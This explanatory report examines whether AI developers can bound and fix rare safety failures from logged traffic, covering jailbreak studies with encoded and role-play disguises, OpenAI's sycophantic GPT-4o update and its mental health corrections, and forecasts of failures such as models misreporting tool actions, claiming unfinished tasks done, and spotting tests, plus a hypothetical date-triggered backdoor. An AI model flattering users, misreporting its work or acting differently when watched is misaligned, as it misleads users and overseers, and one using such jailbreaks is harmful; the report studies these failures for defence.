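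Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, gives the extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each causing a failure once in a billion hours. The whole system therefore fails about once in 1,000 hours, and an attacker needs roughly that long to find a bug. A defender who tests for a million hours finds only about 1,000 of the million bugs, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the attacker's bug is about 1 in 1,000.

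A developer can also be slow to act on what it finds. Anderson, citing Adams, says that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. An AI developer might similarly wait for several examples of a failure before training against it. Of the 1,000 equally rare classes, a developer that waited for the eighth example would still have about 988 uncorrected after 30 million prompts, compared with 50 for one that acted on the first. The developer that waited would still have about 220 uncorrected after 100 million prompts.

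### From programs to language models

Most of this reasoning doesn't depend on computer code, but it requires a stable source of prompts and, as Anderson notes for software, a single definition of failure throughout. A developer that tightens its rules creates new failure classes without changing the model, so its earlier failure counts no longer apply.

The randomness of a language model's answers is easy to account for. Elicitation probability is the chance that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour when the model's answer is sampled at random. If every prompt in a class has a 1% elicitation probability for a harmful answer, then p_i is 1% of the frequency of those prompts. A failure from the class then takes, on average, a hundred times as long to appear in the log as it would if the model failed every time.

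It is less clear that a model's failures form separate classes. A programmer can often trace a crash to particular lines of code, and two crashes with the same cause count as one bug. A language model has no such lines to inspect, and there may be no clear boundary between one kind of failure and another. If each of the 1,000 equally rare classes were really ten narrower classes, each a tenth as frequent and needing its own correction, the failure rate after 30 million prompts would be 1 in 13,500 instead of 1 in 200,000. A correction could also repair more than one class. If each repaired ten, the first million prompts would cut the failure rate by 63%, compared with less than 10% in the original calculation.

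The assumption of perfect repairs isn't quite true even of software. Brady and colleagues discuss a proposal to count each repair as removing only 0.85 of a bug, which barely changes their conclusions. They add that programmers can rerun automated tests after every change and quickly remove new bugs in the parts the tests cover. An AI developer can similarly rerun logged prompts after each round of training. But a programmer's fix may change only a few lines, while training can adjust numbers throughout the model. Training could therefore cause new failures on prompts that have little to do with the correction and don't appear in the log.

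Linger describes older software projects in which fixes introduced new errors as fast as they removed old ones. If corrections in safety training did the same, the failure rate could level off even if the developer corrected every failure it saw, no matter how much traffic it collected.

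## How a logged failure becomes training, and how far the correction reaches

To correct a logged failure, a developer must first have permission to use the conversation, then notice the failure, decide what the model should have answered, and train it to answer that way. Some failures are lost at each step, and training on the rest must also improve the model's answers to prompts that aren't in the log. An ideal developer would repair a whole failure class as soon as one example of it reached the log.

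### From the log to the training set

Some failures never reach training because the developer lacks permission to train on the conversations or has already deleted them. For the rest, a classifier, a grading model or a user has to flag the failure, and a reviewer has to agree that it is a failure.

Suppose a failure class makes up one message in a million. The developer is allowed to use 40% of its traffic, its classifiers flag half of the failures there, and reviewers confirm 75% of those (all three figures are invented). Then 15% of the failures reach the training set. To be 95% sure of getting at least one example, the developer needs 20 million messages, compared with three million if every failure reached the training set. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 pace, that takes about 12 minutes instead of two.

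As with the rule of three, more traffic makes up for failures lost at random, but not for a kind of failure that the developer loses every time. The failure rate cannot fall below the combined frequency of the classes that go uncorrected for this reason. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass does not reflect this limit, because it counts only failures that the grader recognised.

A developer can miss a class because it occurs only in traffic the developer can't use, because the developer's rules don't count it as a failure, or because the evidence is too spread out. In describing its later work on self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle and scattered across many messages, or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and cyber safety.

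User reports can reveal failures that no classifier was built to find, but they depend on the user being unhappy with the response, so someone who asked for weapon instructions and got them is unlikely to report it.

Once the developer has its examples, it needs better answers to train on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, OpenAI rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including whether the response is correct, safe and liked by users. The effect of a safety correction therefore depends on how much weight it gets relative to the other signals.

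### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 mental health update is an unusually well documented example. OpenAI had outside mental health and safety experts review its definitions and policies before it changed the model and the product.

OpenAI's guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. The model should respond to delusions with empathy but avoid affirming baseless beliefs. It should notice indirect as well as direct signals of suicide risk.

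| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unsatisfactory responses in traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Score on difficult test conversations, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

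The first two rows describe users, not failures. OpenAI didn't publish how often ChatGPT answered these messages badly before the 65% cut, so nobody outside the company can work out how many failures remain.

These topics are also fairly common by the standards of a large service. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, 0.01% of messages is 250,000 a day. If a kind of prompt arrived once in ten million messages, OpenAI would have 250 a day to study. The update is good evidence that a developer can correct a known problem that has plenty of examples, but much weaker evidence that it can correct the rarest problems.

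OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to score it, so a mistake in a guide wouldn't lower the score. The clinicians provided a partly separate check. They compared more than 1,800 responses and found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. However, they compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

The traffic figures may also reflect a change in the product. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this switch happens one message at a time, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025). OpenAI says it observed the 65% fall for self-harm while rolling out both additional safeguards and the improved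 model. The scores on difficult test conversations compare the models themselves, so they are better evidence about the training.

### When users' approval was the training signal

Six months earlier, OpenAI had relied partly on its users to judge which answers were good. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

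The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes in the update, including ones to memory, may also have contributed, so it isn't clear how much of the damage the ratings caused.

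Here the label marked a failure as a good answer, which is worse than a grader overlooking it, because an overlooked failure leaves the model unchanged. Whenever a user rewarded a sycophantic answer, training made similar answers more likely, so more traffic of that kind would have made the model worse.

The checks before release missed the problem partly because they had the same weakness. In OpenAI's A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Its other tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

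By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see a problem from early usage and internal signals. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Real use revealed the failure quickly, as supporters of learning from traffic would expect. But OpenAI staff had to interpret the evidence, because the ratings alone had been misleading. OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

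### New wording and unfamiliar settings

When a correction goes in the right direction, the developer wants it to cover more than the logged prompts. The October 2025 update gives some idea of how far one correction spread. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on 13 categories of deliberately difficult prompts. Unsafe responses fell from 73% to 7% for mental health, from 49% to 2% for emotional reliance, and by nearly half in the two self-harm categories. In less closely related categories, the changes were mostly smaller. Unsafe responses fell from 28% to 20% for non-violent crime and from 22% to 21% for threatening hate, but rose from 6.7% to 7.5% for extremism.

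Unsafe responses fell by a third to a half on prompts that combined a harmful request with a known jailbreak. Some of this could be spillover from the mental health training, but OpenAI could also have trained on these problems directly, since it doesn't list everything else that changed between August and October.

Long conversations are one setting where earlier corrections had weakened. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards worked in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. Because OpenAI already knew that length was the problem, it could build a test for the October update from long conversations about self-harm and suicide that were especially likely to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on this test.

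Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the standard explanation for gaps like this, which they called mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. The model can therefore understand a request in some forms that nobody has taught it to refuse. (They also described a second cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.)

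Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and disguised them with a text encoding. The encoding raised the share of requests that GPT-4 answered from 3% to 34%, and the share that Claude v1.3 answered from 0% to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoding, which protected it. A more capable model can therefore have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked, even if its safety training is just as good.

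Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's publications as evidence that the company had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play jailbreak they tried on the model failed, including some that worked on GPT-4, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of their other jailbreaks succeeded. The targeted training seems to have covered role play thoroughly but left the model vulnerable to other kinds of jailbreak.

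Wei and colleagues list translation among the possible disguises but didn't measure it separately. The results with encoded text made them cautious about how far to extend developers' earlier claims that safety training carries over from one language to another. They add that a filter less capable than the model may fail to recognise a disguised request. The same disguise could then defeat the refusal training and keep the failure out of the training set.

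### Training a model to ignore the disguise

These models are more than three years old, and researchers have since tried to make corrections reach further. One approach, consistency training, uses pairs of prompts that should get the same response, such as a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. If the model already refuses the plain version, the developer can train it to refuse the jailbreak version too.

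The older form of this training works by imitation. The model answers the plain request, and a copy of it learns to give that answer to the disguised request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches the copy to memorise particular wordings. In their version, a "student" copy writes its own response to the disguised prompt, and an unchanged "teacher" copy, which sees only the plain prompt, scores each token. For token y_t the score is

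δ_t = log P_student(y_t | disguised prompt) − log P_teacher(y_t | plain prompt)

where both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. A positive score means that the student was more likely to write that token than the teacher would have been. Training lowers the average score, so the student learns to respond as if the disguise weren't there.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions, then tested the models on different requests. Fixed jailbreaks worked on the original models 32% to 38% of the time. This fell to at most 4% after imitation training and at most 1% after the new method.

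A harder test used an adaptive attacker, a separate language model that Han and colleagues trained against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests and could revise its prompts after seeing each response. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | No consistency training | Imitation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
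| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

(Han and colleagues give conflicting figures for imitation in different parts of the paper. These come from their itemised results.)

A correction based on 100 examples therefore extended to new harmful requests and to new prompts the attacker wrote. But the fixed jailbreaks in training and testing all used role play or invented scenarios, and the attacker started from examples of the same type. Han and colleagues didn't test encodings or the other disguises that had still worked on Claude v1.3. Even for role play and invented scenarios, they calculate that zero successes on 83 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.4%.

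The same method reduced sycophancy. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the three models chose it 15.4% of the time originally, 11.2% after imitation training and 8.1% after the new method. The models would have made some of these mistakes without the suggestion. The suggestion itself raised the rate by 6 to 13 percentage points in the original models and by 1 to 4 after the new method.

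Han and colleagues' widest test of generalisation used safety warnings. They gave the teacher a relevant fact, such as that dry ice needs ventilation, and trained the student to mention it unprompted. They trained on facts about medicine, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, then tested on facts about animals, children and the outdoors. The new method beat imitation on two of the three models and matched it on the third, which suggests that a correction can sometimes carry over to quite different subjects.

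The method can only spread good behaviour that the model already shows in some form. If the model also fails on the plain request, the teacher provides no useful training signal. To apply the method to a logged failure, a developer would also have to work out the plain version of the prompt.

### The same training can leave different weaknesses

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety data determines which weaknesses remain in a model. If it does, a jailbreak found on one model should be a reliable guide to the next. The researchers pretrained three models separately on each of 25 data collections. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models with one billion parameters each.

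Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The share of a prompt's answers that weren't refusals estimates its elicitation probability. Chang and colleagues then calculated how closely these shares agreed between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models shared | Average correlation | Chance that a highly reliable jailbreak for one is highly reliable for the other |
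|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same data but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

A highly reliable jailbreak here is one that gets past the model at least nine times in ten. Repeating the safety training in a different order left almost the same weaknesses, while a new pretraining run changed them noticeably, even on identical data. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run from the same random seed, so that only the hardware, the software and tiny variations in computation could differ. The correlation with the original run was only about 0.84, so which jailbreaks worked depended partly on chance variation in training.

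The data mattered more for how often the models failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models in average non-refusal rate.

A correlation of 0.81 is high, so an old log is still useful for a newly pretrained model. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on another model trained on the same data. But the comparison applies in both directions, so the new model will also have some reliable weaknesses that are missing from the old log because the old model lacked them. Attack rankings carried over less well. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another pretraining run only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when the models shared a run.

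These models are tiny by current standards, and it is unknown whether the result holds for large ones. The automatic grader was also unreliable. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a correction based on a manual audit lowered that to 28%. In a smaller check of four models using only human labels, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely, although the size of the difference was very uncertain. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data on one set of models and saw much the same pattern, but they didn't test whether one extra correction would have the same reach in two different models.

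### The price of a wider correction

A broader correction can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. When Wei and colleagues put a harmless request inside the role-play jailbreaks, Claude v1.3 refused it too. The model may have learned to refuse the role-play format rather than harmful requests.

Even a small increase in mistaken refusals can outnumber the rare failures that a correction prevents. Suppose a correction removes a failure that occurs once in ten million messages, but makes the model refuse one more harmless message in every 100,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it prevents 250 failures and causes 25,000 mistaken refusals daily. Most people would accept 100 mistaken refusals to stop one set of working weapon instructions, but perhaps not to stop one rude joke.

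Han and colleagues measured this side effect for safety warnings, where a model could pass the main test by refusing. On harmless questions about similar subjects, one model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after the new training, and the other two models' scores did not fall. This check counted only one-sentence refusals as mistakes, so a longer answer that avoided the question would have passed.

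The jailbreak training sometimes damaged the models more generally. Imitation made gpt-oss-20b resist every attack, but its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 91% to 7%, leaving it of little use to anyone. The new method left the same model at 88% but did less well on Qwen3-8B, whose mathematics score fell from 81% to 59%. That drop seems too large to call minimal degradation.

Later training can also undo part of a correction. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 Instant alongside its predecessor, the October version of GPT-5 Instant. Unsafe responses rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on the difficult mental health prompts and from 1.4% to 5.5% on those about emotional reliance. Both rates were still far below the August version's 75% and 31%. Unsafe responses also fell between the October version and GPT-5.1 Instant in other categories, from 26% to 16% for harassment and from 19% to 10% for hate.

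The same August model scored 0.69 on emotional reliance in one document and 0.51 in the other, so these figures aren't comparable with those from October. Willison complained that OpenAI says almost nothing about what the tests contain beyond the category names. If the mental health test still had more than 1,000 conversations, as it did in October, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

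OpenAI could see the drop because it had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. If a developer corrects a rare failure but doesn't add a test for it, later training could bring the failure back, and the developer might not find out until it appears in the log again.

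## Whether future prompts resemble past ones

The rule of three and the missing-mass estimate apply to future traffic only if past and future prompts are independent and identically distributed. Either condition can fail without the other. If the mix of prompts changes, the model may fail more often than it did in the log. If prompts depend on one another, the log holds less information than its size suggests, so the developer's bound is too low even if the mix stays the same.

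### When the mix of prompts changes

For each possible prompt x, let past(x) be its share of past traffic, future(x) its share of future traffic, and fail(x) the chance that the model fails on it. If the model stays the same, its two failure rates are

past rate = Σ past(x) × fail(x)

future rate = Σ future(x) × fail(x)

Suppose no prompt is more than W times likelier in future traffic than in past traffic. Every term in the second sum is then at most W times the matching term in the first, so

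future rate ≤ W × past rate

If each class of prompts becomes at most W times as frequent, the future failure rate is at most W times the past rate. For example, if a million past prompts without a failure show that the past rate is below 3 in a million, the future rate is below 3W in a million. The same limit applies to the failures that remain after a round of corrections.

W is small for many everyday changes. Suppose coursework questions make up 10% of traffic in the summer and 20% in September, and the other prompts keep their relative proportions. Coursework's share has doubled, so W is 2 and the bound rises to 6 in a million.

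W becomes large when a rare kind of prompt becomes common. For example, questions about one laboratory technique might make up 1 in 100,000 past prompts, then become much more common after a company builds the model into software for people who use that technique.

| Share of future prompts about the technique | W | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (no change) | 1 | 3 in a million |
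| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100% (the company's own users) | 100,000 | 30% |

A million clean prompts give the developer only a very weak bound for the company's own users, because only about ten of those prompts concerned the technique. Ten clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for small samples.) To bound the failure rate for these users at 3 in a million, the developer would need 100 billion prompts of ordinary traffic.

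The bound describes the worst case, in which all the failures lie in the part of the traffic that grows most. If the model answers laboratory questions as safely as any others, the new users won't raise the failure rate, but ten prompts are too few for the developer to tell whether this is so. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, says the main reason to care about failures too rare for sampling to find is that a change in the inputs can make them much more likely. Traffic from people who deliberately search for failures is an extreme example of such a change, because they send mostly unusual prompts.

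### How much prompts change in practice

A developer can't measure W prompt by prompt, because most long prompts never appear twice. It has to compare groups of prompts, such as topics or languages, which can miss growth within a group. For example, chemistry questions could stay at 1% of traffic while one rare kind of chemistry question became a thousand times more common.

Overall change in the traffic is easier to measure. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares samples of 1,000 English-language prompts from WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. Its measures include MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when two collections of text overlap more.

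| Prompts compared | Average MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Random samples of the whole collection | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Different periods | 0.54 |
| Different places, such as California and Tokyo | 0.05 |

The longer the gap between two periods, the less their prompts overlapped. Seegmiller and Preum read some of the prompts and found that later ones tended to be longer and to give more explicit formatting instructions.

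They also tested whether this matters for a model trained on older prompts. They trained three small open models on prompts from one source and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Models trained only on earlier prompts lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, a fairly small disadvantage. Models trained on prompts from a different group of users or a different place lost about 88% and won at most 2%. The comparisons measured answer quality, not safety.

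The similarity score can't replace W. If a class of harmful prompts grew from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, it would add about one prompt to a sample of 1,000. The score would hardly change, but W would be at least 1,000. If everyone started writing longer prompts about the same subjects, the score might fall a lot even if the failure rate stayed the same.

### When prompts come in clusters

Prompts from the same conversation or the same user tend to resemble each other. Suppose a log contains n prompts, grouped into independent clusters of m prompts each. Let r be the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same cluster. Then r is 0 if a failure on one prompt makes a failure on the other no more likely, and 1 if the two always pass or fail together.

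If v is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, the number of failures in a cluster has variance

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The first term comes from the m separate results and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each of which adds rv. Independent prompts would give only mv. The log is therefore worth a smaller number of independent prompts, called the effective sample size:

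n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 50 prompts per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so a million clean prompts are worth about 93,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 to 32 in a million, and the developer can't rule out as many as 32,000 failures in the next billion prompts, up from 3,000.

Failures may come in bunches. If every conversation that contains a failure contains about 11 of them, the developer has only an eleventh as many such conversations to find as if each failure were in a separate conversation. Other patterns with the same correlation would be easier to detect, so the formula is cautious for a clean log.

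Very large clusters weaken the bound much more. Suppose a million prompts came from 100 business customers, each of which sent 10,000 prompts from its own software. With the same correlation of 0.2, they provide only as much information as 500 independent prompts, and the bound is 0.6%. More prompts from the same customers would hardly help. Seegmiller and Preum found signs of this kind of use in WildChat, where high-volume users sent templated, repetitive prompts. This may also explain part of the 88% loss rate between user groups, because a model trained on a group's prompts may have seen near copies of that group's test prompts.

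A developer can reduce the problem by taking one prompt from each user. But this gives occasional users as much weight as heavy ones, so the sample no longer has the same mix as the traffic. The developer could instead keep all the prompts and calculate the effective sample size, but this requires r. It can estimate r for failures it has seen, but a failure it has never seen may cluster differently. For example, a trick that spread through social media could lead thousands of people who had never met to send similar prompts.

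### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The W-fold bound applies to one fixed model. When a developer releases a new model, both fail(x) and the traffic change. Deployment simulation addresses this by measuring how the new model responds to old prompts.

Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and had the new model write the next response. They then used an automated audit to look for new kinds of failure and a GPT-5 model to grade the responses for known kinds. The share of responses that failed was their forecast of the failure rate after release. Once the model was released, they graded real traffic the same way to measure the actual rate.

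The study covered roughly 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026, and about 200,000 came from each of the other models, going back to August 2025. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories. Eleven were types of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task, and signs that the model thought it was being tested.

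The simplest forecast was whether a failure would become more or less common. For forbidden content, the researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had caused failures before. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses were on extremism, where the models gave no unsafe answers to the test prompts before or after the change, so there was no direction to read from the results. With the misalignment categories included, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

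With 12 successes in only 13 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the existing tests nine times, so neither did much better than guessing.

The table shows some of the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 alongside the real ones, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
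|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation anticipated that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' actions three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that the old rate could not have shown. It did badly on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. It predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

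OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. Over 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

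The researchers predicted that the simulation would beat this simple baseline, but the data didn't support that prediction. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real counts. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as support). The result depended heavily on a few common failures. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have trailed by more if lying about tools were excluded.

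The simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is useful because large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the researchers registered only the first set before the release in March. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Later they corrected two errors in the comparison figures. None of the three versions showed a significant advantage over the old rates.

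### Why the replay caused the largest errors

A forecast can be wrong because users' prompts changed or because the replay didn't reproduce how the model behaves in the real product. To measure the replay error separately, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 traffic through GPT-5.4 and compared the failure rates with those in the real product. The model and the mix of prompts were the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay. To measure the effect of changed prompts, they also replayed older GPT-5.2 traffic through GPT-5.4 and compared the two replays, which differed only in their prompts.

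The replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the responses through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking is a failure in how the model uses a tool, so a difference in the surrounding software could plausibly affect it strongly. A larger log would not have helped, because the replay would have repeated the same mistake on every prompt.

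Changes in the prompts had a fairly modest effect. The GPT-5.2 traffic came from December and January and the GPT-5.4 traffic from March, and the new mix of prompts changed no category's failure rate by more than about 2.5-fold. Failure rates also varied from week to week under the same model. For a typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating system prompts during these periods. The researchers concluded that they might have done better by using only the most recent traffic.

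Replay becomes harder when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools. The result of each step may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. The developer also can't run an unreleased model on live systems just to see whether it does damage. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. The imitating model could see the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of real tool results. It also had read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The simulation fooled it 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would mean it was guessing. However, the judge was the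 same kind of model as the imitator, and might have overlooked mistakes that a different judge would notice.

### A public log from 2023 and 2024

Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts from a much older log, replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. WildChat's users had talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two to three years before OpenAI released the models in the study. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right about which of two models would fail less often in 64% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%.

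This loss of accuracy is surprisingly small given how much prompts drifted within WildChat. Evidently the text of prompts can change a lot without much change in how often a model produces, for example, hateful content. For broad categories of failure in ordinary chat, which model is answering may matter more than exactly what people ask.

Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. They were worst for six categories involving agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has few conversations of this kind. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

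Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. That figure is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme ratios may dominate one average and not the other. Errors in the agentic categories were also significantly larger on a separate statistical measure that allows for small counts, so the conclusion that these categories had larger errors seems sound.

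Testing on old WildChat prompts uncovered at least one failure that the models in the original log could not have shown. GPT-5.1 was the first model in the series to use the browser as a calculator, and it did so about as often on these prompts as in real use. Old prompts can therefore be used to find a new failure if people were already making the kind of request that causes it.

### What the replay says about ordinary use

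These results suggest that, for ordinary chat over a few months, past traffic is a reasonable guide to future traffic. A developer that knows how often a common type of failure occurs on its recent prompts can expect the new mix of prompts to change that rate by a factor of two or three at most. This is much smaller than the worst-case change under the W-fold bound.

The evidence is far weaker for rare failures, because even the least common of the 20 categories occurred in about 1 in 45,000 of GPT-5.4's responses. Each category also combines many classes of failure, so its overall rate can stay steady while one class becomes much more common. If a class of harassment grew a thousandfold, from 1 in 100 million responses to 1 in 100,000, the harassment rate would rise only from 63 to 64 per 100,000. Nobody would notice the growth from the category's rate, even though W for the prompts behind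 it would be 1,000.

Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit for new types of misalignment would detect any that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. It found none, which rules out new types that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations, provided that the assumption is right and there are no more than ten such types. A slightly rarer type could still occur about 70,000 times a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume. The researchers' evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from one fairly common failure, calculator hacking, which it detected in hindsight.

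The simulation can't reliably measure known failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI recommends using it alongside tests that target rare failures directly.

Except for the Codex experiment, the results also apply only to the consumer chats the researchers sampled. The laboratory software in the earlier example would have sent its prompts through the API, so replaying consumer chats would have shown very little about those prompts.

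### Prompts that no log contains

Some future prompts have no counterpart in past traffic. If past(x) is zero and future(x) isn't, no finite W exists and the log gives no bound. In a sense this is true of nearly every long prompt, since its exact wording is new, but a model usually responds to a new prompt much as it does to similar old ones. The problem is prompts that differ from all past ones in a way that changes the model's behaviour.

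Hilton gives the example of a model that checks each input for signs of the current year. It behaves normally until it infers that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. This behavior would not appear in any log from before 2032, however long, unless a prompt led the model to infer that 2032 had already arrived. The developer could try to trigger it by putting false dates in old newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that other details didn't fit and infer that it was being tested.

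Replaying real conversations gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than traditional tests do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations from traditional tests. But the replayed conversations came from 2025 and 2026, so they couldn't have shown what a model would do in 2032. Hilton's model is a thought experiment, and nobody has found a deployed model that behaves like it.

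New tools are a more immediate example. If a developer gives a chatbot access to users' email, past traffic contains no prompts in which the model could read or send a message. The developer can invent test prompts, but the rule of three applies only to a random sample of real use, and the sample size for the new tool is zero. The developer could release the tool to a small group first and start counting then. After 100,000 clean uses, the bound for similar users would be 3 in 100,000. But the first users may not be typical. Seegmiller and Preum grouped users partly by how early they had started using the service, and the groups' prompts differed clearly.

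A more capable model can also create new inputs for itself. When an agent works on a task, much of what it reads results from its own earlier actions. An older model and a newer one can therefore start from the same request and end up in quite different situations, and the older model's log will contain only the situations it reached.

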